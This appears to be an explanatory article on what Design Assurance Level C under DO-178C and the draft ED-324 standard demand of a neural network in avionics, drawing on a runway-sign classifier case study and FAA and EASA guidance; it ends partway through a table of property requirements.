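# What avionics assurance at Level C demands of a neural network: requirements on the model and the behaviour that training adds

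## Assurance levels, requirements and learned components

Aircraft rely on software to navigate, hold a course, warn the crew and run the engines. An aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe, must approve that software before the aircraft may carry passengers. Flight tests alone do not provide enough evidence for approval, because most dangerous faults are rare. The authorities therefore also examine how the manufacturer developed the software, including what requirements its engineers wrote, how the code implements them and what the tests covered. They ask for more of this evidence when a failure could do more harm.

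Machine learning (ML) fits this arrangement badly. A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image learns its behaviour from training data, and no engineer writes that behaviour down. Since 2019, a joint committee of industry, authorities and universities has been drafting a standard for such components. The draft first issue goes no higher than Design Assurance Level C, the middle of five levels of rigour.

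### Failure categories and assurance levels

Before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if it lost one of them, or if the function kept running but gave wrong results. An altimeter that reads 1,000 feet too high, for example, is usually worse than one that goes blank. Each such outcome is called a failure condition. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, engineers must also consider the phase of flight, bad conditions and outside events, so the same fault can be rated more severe during an approach in cloud than during cruise in clear weather.

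Engineers then sort the failure conditions by severity, and the severity sets both a probability target and a Design Assurance Level (DAL).

| Category | Effect | Target on large aeroplanes, per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to work reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | About 1 in 10 million | B |
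| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin; crew actions well within their abilities | No figure to demonstrate | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

After a major failure, the crew can still control the aircraft, but with a noticeably smaller safety margin. The aircraft may have lost useful capabilities, or the pilots may have so much extra work that they become less efficient. Passengers may suffer physical distress, and some may be hurt. A major failure differs from a hazardous one mainly in that the pilots can still be expected to do their job accurately and completely.

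The rules for large aeroplanes require a major failure condition to be "remote", which EASA interprets as an average probability of the order of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less, as restated by the training firm Sassofia (2024). This average is the predicted number of occurrences over the whole life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have the same major failure about 30 times a year and still meet the target. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the much stricter figure for catastrophic failures is derived. The target for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. Dividing this among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident gives one in a billion hours for each.

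Such figures suit parts that wear out or break at random, but software does neither. A mistake in software takes effect every time the triggering circumstances arise, and nobody knows beforehand how often that will be. The FAA's guidance therefore separates failures from errors, such as a mistake in a requirement or in the design, which may cause failures. It relies on development assurance to deal with errors, and defines this as "all planned and systematic actions" that substantiate, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected them. The DAL sets how much of this the developer must do. The claim made for Level C software is that its development process removes enough errors for a function whose failure would be major, not that the software fails once in 100,000 hours.

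Engineers assign separate levels to the function and to each item, the hardware or software that carries out the function. A well-separated backup may justify a lower level for an item than for the function it serves.

On small aircraft, both the failure limits and the link between failure category and assurance level are looser. For the lightest piston aeroplanes, the FAA's guidance accepts about one major failure in 10,000 hours. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, which writes Europe's avionics standards, a catastrophic failure leads to DAL A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only DAL C on many small general-aviation aircraft. A limit of "up to DAL C" therefore does not always exclude failures worse than major, and in a light aircraft it can admit a component whose failure would kill everyone on board. EUROCAE nevertheless holds that developers often have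 to work to Level C where something between C and D would match the risk. One of its working groups is drafting a lighter software standard for those cases, intended to cover AI among other techniques.

### From a requirement to a tested program

The core document for airborne software is DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It organises development as a chain of increasingly detailed requirements. For a low-fuel warning, a system requirement might be to warn the crew when the remaining fuel will last less than 30 minutes. Software engineers turn this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as compute the remaining time once a second and switch on the warning within two seconds of that time dropping below 30 minutes. Low-level requirements then define the calculation in enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. They might say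 to divide the measured fuel quantity by the average flow over the last 60 seconds, with specified units and rounding. Testers work from the requirements, feeding in quantities and flows and comparing the program's output with what the requirements specify.

During design, someone notices that the flow sensor can fail and report zero, which would make the software divide by zero. The designer decides that the software shall keep using the last valid reading for ten seconds. This behaviour is not part of the system requirement. It is a derived requirement, one that arises during design and does not trace to a higher one. The developer must report it to the safety assessment so that the safety engineers can judge whether an old reading might hide a real leak.

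Reviewers follow the chain in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code that fulfils it and a test that confirms it, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. The developer must remove or account for any code that does not. How much of the chain an authority wants to see depends on the level. For example, the objectives cover low-level requirements at Level C and above, but not at Level D.

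Assurance aims to establish confidence that a system performs its intended function and is "free of unacceptable unintended behavior", according to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news publication. The second part is harder to establish, because tests can show that the warning comes on at 29 minutes but not that the program does nothing else. For conventional software, the upward trace provides much of the evidence, since behaviour needs code and all the code has a documented reason. A complete assurance case has to argue that the requirements are right, that the product meets them, that it does nothing else that is harmful, and that the evidence applies to the version that flies.

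### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. Its basic element, the unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for φ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last one produces the result, such as the position of a runway's corners. A single layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each contains a million weights.

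The weights start out as random numbers, and the results are worthless. In supervised learning, developers collect examples together with the correct answers, for instance images in which people have labelled every aeroplane, bird and drone. A training program runs some examples through the network and computes a loss L, a number that grows with the distance between the network's outputs and the correct answers. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step the right way:

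w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. When the results are good enough, the developers stop training and freeze the weights, so the network does not learn on board.

In EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the scope statement of the group that works on the ML standard, AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. For a frozen network this is misleading. Chance enters during training, where random starting weights and a random order of examples mean that two runs on the same data usually end in two different networks. Once the weights are fixed, only fixed arithmetic remains. As The Air Current notes, a frozen model on suitable hardware may well be deterministic, with the same output for the same input every time. (The hardware matters because some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order,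 which changes the rounding.)

Determinism makes a test repeatable but gives no information about untested inputs. Even a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ forms, so almost all of them will go untested. Conventional programs also have more possible inputs than anyone could test, but a tester can tell from their code which inputs they treat alike, and can't tell this from a list of weights. In the low-fuel program, for example, all values under 30 minutes take the same branch, so a few tests near the boundary can stand for the rest.

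The trace from requirement to code also breaks. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing that the joint committee gave to an FAA meeting, says that people cannot directly understand the design of an ML model, and that its machine-produced low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs. For example, no requirement explains why one weight is 0.037 and not 0.041. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Engineers can still write down what the component is for, how accurate it must be and when it must work, so *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) is too sweeping when it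 calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. But engineers lose the trace from those requirements to the low-level design, and with it the usual argument that the component contains nothing unrequested.

High accuracy alone is not enough. A network that processes ten camera frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them is wrong 36 times an hour, while the target for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours. The surrounding system therefore has to stop a single wrong output from becoming a failure. The committee's briefing describes a deployed ML model as software, and so either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also describes safety in ML as a matter of performance at thresholds and of accepted error. These two statements are compatible only if the requirement specifies how much error, and of what kind, the system can tolerate,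 so that a model that errs within those limits counts as correct.

### The ML constituent and its operational design domain

EASA responded to the gap by defining the ML constituent, an idea the joint committee adopted. An ML constituent is a bounded set of one or more ML models, together with the data processing they need to run, which developers assure "as a single entity". The data processing is included because a network's weights are only meaningful together with it. If the software that prepares camera images scales their brightness differently from the software used in training, the same weights give different answers.

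In the usual hierarchy, system requirements go directly to items. The ML constituent adds a level between the system and its items. It can contain several items, some of them entirely conventional, or be part of a single item. The established system and safety processes apply unchanged above this level, starting with the functional hazard assessment.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies the idea to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. The constituent is the model plus the data processing needed to run it. An earlier study had followed EASA's guidance alone and had not spelled out the requirements on the system and the constituent. The engineers on the newer project found that they could not verify the on-board implementation without these requirements.

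Their process has the shape of a W, two V's side by side. The first V covers the design, including requirements, data, training, and checks on the trained model. In the second, engineers convert the trained model into the inference model, which runs on the aircraft, and verify it on the target hardware. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which deals with a processor for neural networks, describes the second V as relying on existing documents, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. Most of the new material is in the first V. EASA calls it learning assurance, meaning evidence that the training data are correct and complete and that the model performs well on data not used in training.

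The operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the ML constituent is meant to work, sets the limits of that evidence. Engineers break the ODD down into parameters, each with a range. For a camera-based landing aid, one of the worked cases in EASA's guidance, these might include the distance to the runway, the height of the sun and the visibility. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect. It also limits what they may claim, since testing a network on dry runways in daylight provides no evidence of how it performs in snow at night.

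EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, and the two can differ. An aircraft may be allowed to land in rain even though the ODD of its landing aid excludes rain, in which case something else on board must detect the rain and disable the aid. Deriving one domain from the other is still largely left to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for offering only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the system's operation into an ODD and then into networks, with a trace between them.

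### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No binding European rule specific to neural networks on aircraft is yet in force, and the industry standard is still a draft. The most developed published text is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 2 appeared in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people, which EASA calls Level 1, and AI that works in a team with them, which it calls Level 2. These levels describe the human's role and are separate from DALs; a Level 1 assistant can need any DAL, depending on what happens when it fails. EASA warns in the foreword that the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects, so it already affects what applicants have to show.

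On 10 November 2025, EASA published a rulemaking proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal builds on Issue 2 and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not published its responses by September, and that a second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

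On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) describes Issue 3 as the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap.

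The standard from SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, is much narrower. It covers airborne and ground equipment. As the committee described the draft in August 2025, the first issue allows only models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze. Developers may not use it if the safety assessment demands more than DAL C for the item, or more than the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Information security and human factors are outside the scope, and a second issue is to cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

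The publication date of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE later gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's working-group page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and there is no public record of publication as of 5 December. The delay matters because regulators and engineers already use the text. EASA's NPA refers to the draft, the helicopter project worked to it, and the industry expects EASA to accept the finished standard as a means of compliance, a recognised way of meeting the rules. Until the standard is published, developers can report compliance only with a draft whose objectives can still change.

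## What Level C asks of a network that Level D does not

While ED-324 remains a draft, DO-178C is the standard against which developers can assess a neural network today. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel apply it to a research prototype that finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. If the system only reads the signs out to the pilot, a failure has minor effects and Level D is enough. They assume Level C for another version, which warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the crew does not react. Both versions contain the same network, and the higher level changes only what the developer has to show about it.

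### The step from Level D to Level C

At Level D, DO-178C mostly covers the software's external behaviour. The developer writes high-level requirements, reports the derived ones to the safety assessment, tests the finished program and shows that every high-level requirement has a test. For the low-fuel warning, the authority would see the rule for when the warning comes on and the tests that confirm it, but not how the program averages the fuel flow, which is up to the developer.

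Level C, unlike Level D, requires the developer to write down the averaging rule as a low-level requirement, trace it to the high-level requirement it serves, and test it. The ten-second rule for a failed sensor is a derived low-level requirement, so the developer must also send it to the safety engineers.

Level C also adds structural coverage. Statement coverage measures whether the tests execute every statement in the program at least once. A statement that no test reaches may belong to a function nobody asked for, or it may mean that a requirement or test is missing. Data and control coupling coverage measures whether the tests exercise the ways components pass data to one another and influence one another's execution. In the fuel program, these would include the link between the part that reads the sensor and the part that calculates the remaining time.

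The runway-sign prototype shows that little of this matters at Level D. Dmitriev and his co-authors listed 11 development and verification objectives for that level, none of which required them to examine the network's weights. They wrote requirements for the network in ordinary sentences, such as that it must process an image within 100 milliseconds and detect signs with an average precision above 95%. They generated 500 images with a flight simulator, kept 30% of them for testing and added about 50 frames from cockpit videos. They then sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group covers. The network scored above 99%.

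Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that a network's requirements do not trace to its weights. This is not a problem at Level D, because the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level.

### Twenty-three added objectives

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, then took the prototype up to Level C. They considered 23 objectives that apply at C but not at D, and reported meeting 14 directly. They covered four by testing the model instead of the executable code, and justified the remaining five by the architecture, in which two differently built networks run in parallel and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. The 23 exclude the objectives on source code, which Level C also adds, because in their view turning a network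 into code differs little from ordinary programming.

| What the objectives ask | Number | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are verifiable, follow standards and contain accurate algorithms | 3 | Peer review of the written requirements |
| Low-level requirements exist | 1 | The trained networks count as low-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and architecture agree with the high-level requirements and are accurate and consistent | 5 | Tests on the networks |
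| Low-level requirements and architecture follow standards | 2 | Peer review of the networks |
| Test cases, procedures and results for the model are correct | 3 | Tracing of test data, and peer review |
| Executable code complies with the low-level requirements and is robust; its test procedures and results are correct | 4 | Tests on the model only |
| Derived low-level requirements, traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, statement coverage | 4 | Two networks and a monitor |
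| Coverage of data and control coupling | 1 | Counted under architecture, but see below |

The 14 direct results vary in strength. Some rest on written requirements, which reviewers can check in the usual way. Others rest on tests, which do provide evidence, but of a different kind from what the standard expects. DO-178C treats accuracy as a property of each low-level requirement, and a reviewer can read the averaging rule in the fuel program and see whether it is right for all fuel flows. A test score, by contrast, is an average over the images that someone happened to collect.

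The four objectives on executable code are unfinished but seem attainable. DO-178C requires tests on the program that will fly. Dmitriev and colleagues tested the model and proposed completing the evidence with back-to-back testing, in which engineers feed the same inputs to the model and the on-board program and compare the outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues see no special difficulty in this step. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, are more worried about it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they warn that moving a model from powerful training computers to limited avionics hardware can introduce subtle discrepancies. They add that engineers can verify the fidelity of the implemented model only after integrating it into the surrounding system or software, not item by item.

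### The five objectives left to the architecture

Objective A-2#5 requires the developer to identify derived low-level requirements and pass them on to the safety assessment. This is easy in the fuel program because the designer who added the ten-second rule knew it was an addition. In a network, training produces additions that nobody decided on. If training has produced a tendency to take any red rectangle for a sign, that tendency is spread over many weights and nothing marks it as extra. Dmitriev and colleagues call identifying derived requirements directly "practically infeasible".

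A-4#6 requires every low-level requirement to trace to a high-level one, and a network's weights have no such trace.

A-7#4 requires test coverage of the low-level requirements. If the network itself serves as those requirements, the developer has to show that the tests cover everything it specifies. But no single image tests one identifiable part of the network in isolation, so there is no list of requirements to check the tests against. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, but there is still no agreed link between these measures and assurance levels.

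A network satisfies A-7#7, statement coverage, too easily. Its code consists largely of loops that multiply and add, and processing one image executes all of them. In their Level D analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. The measure is useful in conventional software because unrequested functions often have their own statements, which the tests fail to reach, but in a network, requested and unrequested behaviour use the same statements.

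The fifth objective must be A-7#8, coverage of data and control coupling, since the other 18 all have a different justification. Yet its table entry does not mention the architecture. It says that traditional methods can satisfy the objective and that verification at source-code level was outside the study. The count therefore disagrees with the table, in which four objectives rest on the architecture and the fifth still needs conventional verification. The table is more convincing, because the links between the camera software, the networks and the monitor are conventional interfaces that engineers know how to test. Inside a network, where each layer feeds the next on every input, a coupling analysis would reveal about as little as statement coverage.

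The architecture does not supply the evidence that the four objectives require. A monitor can stop some wrong outputs, but it does not show what either network has learned beyond its requirements. The formal argument is instead that two sufficiently dissimilar networks may each drop to Level D while the system as a whole stays at Level C. If an authority accepts this, the low-level objectives no longer apply to either network, and the other results go beyond what is required; otherwise, the four objectives remain unmet.

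It is uncertain whether EASA would accept the reduction in level that Dmitriev and colleagues base on redundancy. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's position, a learned component gets no reduction merely because it is part of a larger system, and must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. Redundancy is a better reason than that, so the rule as described does not settle whether a reduction based on it is allowed.

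### The dataset as requirement and the network as design

All of these verdicts depend on which parts of a learned system are treated as requirements, design and code, the categories DO-178C uses. The standard has no category for datasets or weights. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the datasets as high-level requirements because the data directly define the system's behaviour. They treat the trained network as the design, including the low-level requirements, because a programmer can write code straight from it.

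They take the second half of this reading from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, in which engineers describe a function as an executable model, often a block diagram, and produce the code from it. In one DO-331 example, systems engineers build the model and give it to the software team as low-level requirements. The supplement also lets developers verify such a model largely by simulation, if they also check the simulation cases, procedures and results. Testing a network on images looks much like simulating a model, so under this reading the five objectives on accuracy and agreement with requirements count as met.

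Treating the trained network as low-level requirements makes it easy to trace the code to the network, because the code multiplies and adds as the network prescribes. The usual rules for source code therefore still work. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel considered treating the weights as a parameter file instead, like the configuration table of a conventional program. They rejected this because DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. But their own solution only moves the gap in traceability from between requirements and code to between high-level and low-level requirements, where Level C requires a traceability check that Level D does not.

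The analogy with DO-331 is weakest here. An engineer draws the diagram, and another engineer can read the purpose of each block. The supplement could accept simulation in place of some reviews because the model remained open to inspection. Dmitriev and colleagues concede that testing the network solves neither the traceability problem nor the coverage problem.

The other half of the reading, that the dataset is a requirement, is harder to defend. A requirement covers a whole class of situations, while a labelled image gives the right answer for only one. Many networks could fit the same images and behave differently on all other images. If the images were requirements, each error on one of them would also be a violation, so a network with a precision of 96% would satisfy the written requirement of 95% and still violate some of the requirements in its dataset.

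The prototype gives another reason not to treat a dataset as a set of high-level requirements. The team trained its two networks on separate datasets from different flight simulators to keep them from sharing errors. If each dataset were a set of requirements, the networks would implement different requirements for the same function, and their outputs, which the monitor compares, would not be required to agree. The comparison makes sense only because both networks are meant to satisfy the same written text. It seems better to treat that text as the requirement and the dataset as material that has to comply with it.

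On that view, much of the team's work on data is still useful. They wrote explicit requirements for the datasets, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and ranges for distance, camera height and lateral offset. They then tagged the images and used a tool to link each one to the requirements it serves. Reviewers can find real faults this way. In the published matrix, the four times of day account for 552 images but the four kinds of weather for only 480, so 72 images either lack a weather tag or have one that the matrix omits. There is a larger gap between the data requirements and the system requirements. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the images cover distances of only 10 to 16 metres. The figures in the case study are only illustrative, but on a real project this would be a serious finding, and a reviewer could make it just by comparing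 the two lists.

Peer review of the two networks is the stated basis for A-4#5 and A-4#12, under which low-level requirements and software architecture must conform to standards, but nobody can review a network's weights this way. One of the networks is a Faster R-CNN, a common design for finding objects in images, which has about 40 million weights in its standard form. A reviewer who spent one second on each weight would need 15 months of continuous reading and would learn nothing about how the network detects signs.

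The claim does not quite contradict the earlier Level D analysis, which found human review of a network's accuracy and consistency infeasible, because conformity to a standard is a narrower matter. A design standard for networks could limit the types of layer, the number formats and the size of the inputs, and reviewers could check these quickly. However, Dmitriev and colleagues do not name such a standard, and it would not cover the weights, which determine nearly all of the network's behaviour. Design standards for conventional software help keep a design clear enough for others to verify. A review of the layer structure can satisfy the wording of the two objectives, but it does not make the design any more readable. Dmitriev and colleagues decline to take credit for statement coverage because it is easy to achieve and uninformative for a network, and the same caution would have been appropriate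 for these two objectives.

### Stretching the old standard or writing a new one

One reason to work with existing avionics standards is that committees take many years to write new ones, and manufacturers want to use machine learning now. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, call their approach an "incremental evolution of existing assurance practices".

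This approach has been approved at Level D. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how the company would show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle novel questions in individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as a pathfinder. It is a favourable case because the pilot can ignore the advice and engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input with a conventional algorithm, which they cannot do for a camera image.

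The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, by contrast, started from the premise that something new was needed. Its first publication was a Statement of Concerns, which SAE International issued as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE numbers ER-022. The document compares existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers typically build learned components. According to SAE International, the purpose was to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

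The Statement's concerns go beyond traceability. According to the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, they include gaps in the training data, which can lead to unintended behaviour that conventional verification has trouble predicting or detecting. They also include the uncertainty introduced into a conventional system when it has to use outputs whose quality is known only as a probability. The Statement concluded that traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own.

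The words "on their own" allow for some agreement between the two camps. The draft ED-324 keeps DO-178C for the on-board software, and Dmitriev wrote a 2022 outline of a machine-learning development process with Fateh Kaakai, now one of the chairs of the EUROCAE group. The camps differ mainly over what should happen to objectives that a network cannot meet. Under DO-178C, those objectives still apply, and each project has to justify an alternative. A new standard can replace them with objectives suited to learning.

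EASA's 2023 guidance had already gone some way in this direction. Dmitriev and colleagues compared the objectives with it and found no counterpart to A-2#5, A-4#6, A-7#4 or A-7#7. Without these objectives, applicants do not have to argue about what individual weights mean. But there is also no formal reminder that nobody has searched the design for unrequested behaviour, so a replacement standard needs to require such a search.

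Although their methods differ, the FAA and EASA both accept the Statement of Concerns, agree that new guidance is needed, and begin with models that no longer learn in operation. EASA writes general objectives first and then applies them to projects, while the FAA starts with individual applications, preferably ones with little potential for harm, and intends to standardise later.

They also look for assurance in different places. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process, and would put more weight on evaluating the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics on which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

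- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both intended and unintended
- the expected error in use
- the level of confidence in the output, as a statistical figure
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over the domain of valid inputs

Engineers can measure most items on this list from the outside, which avoids the problem of unreadable weights. But the FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is narrower than the concept behind A-2#5. It covers only what the model does with inputs outside its operational design domain, and counts the output for any input inside the domain as intended. Under this definition, a sign detector that reacts to red rectangles on a clear day would show intended behaviour with a high error rate. The error would be detected and count against the model only if the test data happened to contain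 such rectangles.

For manufacturers, the worst outcome would be having to certify every product twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore urge both authorities to endorse the joint standard, recognise each other's findings under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the European Union, and run joint pilot projects. Their employers would pay for the duplicate certification, but the technical disagreement they describe is real.

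*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an FAA research project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, also recommends AI-specific standards and certification processes. It calls for more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI systems work together. The recommendations do not bind the FAA, and they go further than its 2024 roadmap, under which the agency would consider new approaches only where existing methods are clearly insufficient.

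### Why the draft stops at Level C

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE goes no higher than Level C, and up to that level its requirements increase with the severity of a failure's effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA also will not initially accept learned components at Level A or B, because operational experience is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. The joint committee's members have not agreed on any guidance for those levels, so the ceiling reflects present consensus. No one has derived it by calculating how high a level the evidence can support.

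One can argue that a limit of Level C is too high. Level C is the lowest level at which DO-178C requires evidence that a network cannot provide, so a limit based strictly on its objectives would be Level D. The FAA's preference for starting with Level D advisory functions is closer to that position. On some light aircraft, the failure of a Level C component may also be catastrophic. The main argument for admitting Level C is that a major failure on a large aeroplane still leaves the crew in control, so operators can gain experience at a tolerable risk. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the crew and the surrounding system, and does not show that engineers understand the network any better.

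*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report by Paul, Prince and colleagues of GE, applies a different method to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway and would need Level A. It relies on the Overarching Properties, three general conditions proposed as an alternative to long lists of objectives. The developer must argue that the defined behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the product behaves as defined, and that any part of the product not required by that definition has no unacceptable effect. The developer therefore does not have to trace each weight to a requirement. However, the third condition directly requires what traceability and structural coverage were meant to support, and at Level A the argument for it would have to be much stronger than at Level C.

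## Writing requirements for a task nobody can fully specify

A holding-position sign, with white characters on a red background, stands where a taxiway meets a runway, and pilots may not taxi past it without the controller's permission. "Detect the holding-position sign" is a clear system requirement because anyone standing on the taxiway could tell whether the system had met it. At Level C, engineers would normally refine that requirement until a programmer could write code from it. But the program receives only the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, so the refined requirement would have to be a condition on those values.

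An engineer might start with a rule that reports a sign wherever at least 200 adjacent pixels are more than twice as bright in red as in green or blue and enclose some white pixels. The rule misses the sign in fog, where the red fades towards grey, and from far enough away that the sign fills fewer than 200 pixels. It also reports a red fuel truck with white lettering as a sign. The engineer can add an exception for each case, but nobody could tell when the list was complete. The pixels a sign produces depend on the sun, the air, the lens and the background, none of which appear in the requirement.

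*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) compares detecting other aircraft by radar and by camera. A radar emits its own signal, the manufacturer knows the equipment's properties, and physics describes the echo, so engineers can model every step and build the detection rule from the bottom up. A camera depends on light that nobody on board controls, and its images contain no direct measurement of distance to separate a target from the background. Engineers therefore have to work from the top down, training a model on the task and measuring statistically how well it performs.

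Engineers use learning here because they cannot write the requirement as a condition on pixels. If they could, a programmer could implement it without a network and trace every line of code to its requirement. More careful requirements work will not produce that condition. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention two motives for machine learning in aviation: conventional engineering cannot readily solve some problems, such as perception in poor visibility, and learning is more efficient for others. Where efficiency is the only motive, requirements are much easier to write.

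### Networks that imitate a known function

Collision avoidance is the standard example. ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close, takes its advice from precalculated tables. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), explains that these tables are hard to store on certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore train networks to reproduce them in less memory.

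Engineers can require such a network to choose the same advice as the table for every entry. This requirement fully specifies the advice at the entries but not between them, and a computer can check it by running through every entry. Where the compression loses information, a sparse lookup table alongside the network can restore it, so that the two together match the original table. Engineers can study without the network whether the original table gives good advice.

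No such table exists for camera images. Only the images that someone has collected have labels, and two people may label the same image differently if it was taken in thick fog. EASA's guidance on data treats the two cases differently. Test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, but for a surrogate model, which imitates a more detailed one, the test set may consist entirely of the detailed model's output.

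### Thresholds, data requirements and properties

For a perception task, engineers can still write requirements that each cover part of what "detect the sign" means. The most familiar kind is a performance threshold over the operational design domain (ODD). For example:

*The constituent shall find at least 98% of the holding-position signs between 10 and 75 metres away in the test set, and at least 95% in each weather condition of the ODD.*

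The second half is necessary because an average can hide a serious weakness. In the runway-sign prototype of Dmitriev and colleagues, 48 of the 552 images in the published trace table are tagged for snow. A network that missed half the signs in snow but found all the rest would still find 96% overall. Gariel and colleagues therefore propose limits on false alarms and missed targets in specific situations as well as overall. They would tolerate weaker performance in rare, less dangerous situations, but not when another aircraft is very close.

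A threshold does not determine which signs the network may miss. Errors in a random 2% of frames are harmless if the next frame corrects them, but errors in every frame showing one particular sign are not. The result also depends on the mix of images, so the same network can pass on a sunny test set and fail on a foggy one.

Requirements on the data fix that mix. One might read:

*For every pair of weather condition and time of day, the test set shall contain at least 50 images from at least two airports, and two people shall have labelled each image independently.*

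Reviewers can check this by counting tags and inspecting the labelling records. EASA's guidance also includes requirements on the data's origin, accuracy and resolution, its protection against corruption, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models and keep the test set for the end. Gariel and colleagues would ideally have an independent party collect the final test data, and at minimum want it to come from separate flights. But data requirements constrain only what a network learns from, not what it does with new images.

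Engineers can also require a property to hold for every input in a defined set, without stating the right answer for any of them.

| Property | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Bound | For every input in the ODD, the estimated weight of the helicopter shall lie between its empty weight and its maximum take-off weight. |
| Monotonicity | If only the torque needed to hover increases, the estimated weight shall not decrease. |
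| Symmetry | If an encounter is turned upside down, so that an intruder above becomes one below, "descend" shall become "climb". |
| Invariance | If every pixel becomes up to 10% brighter, the reported type of sign shall not change. |

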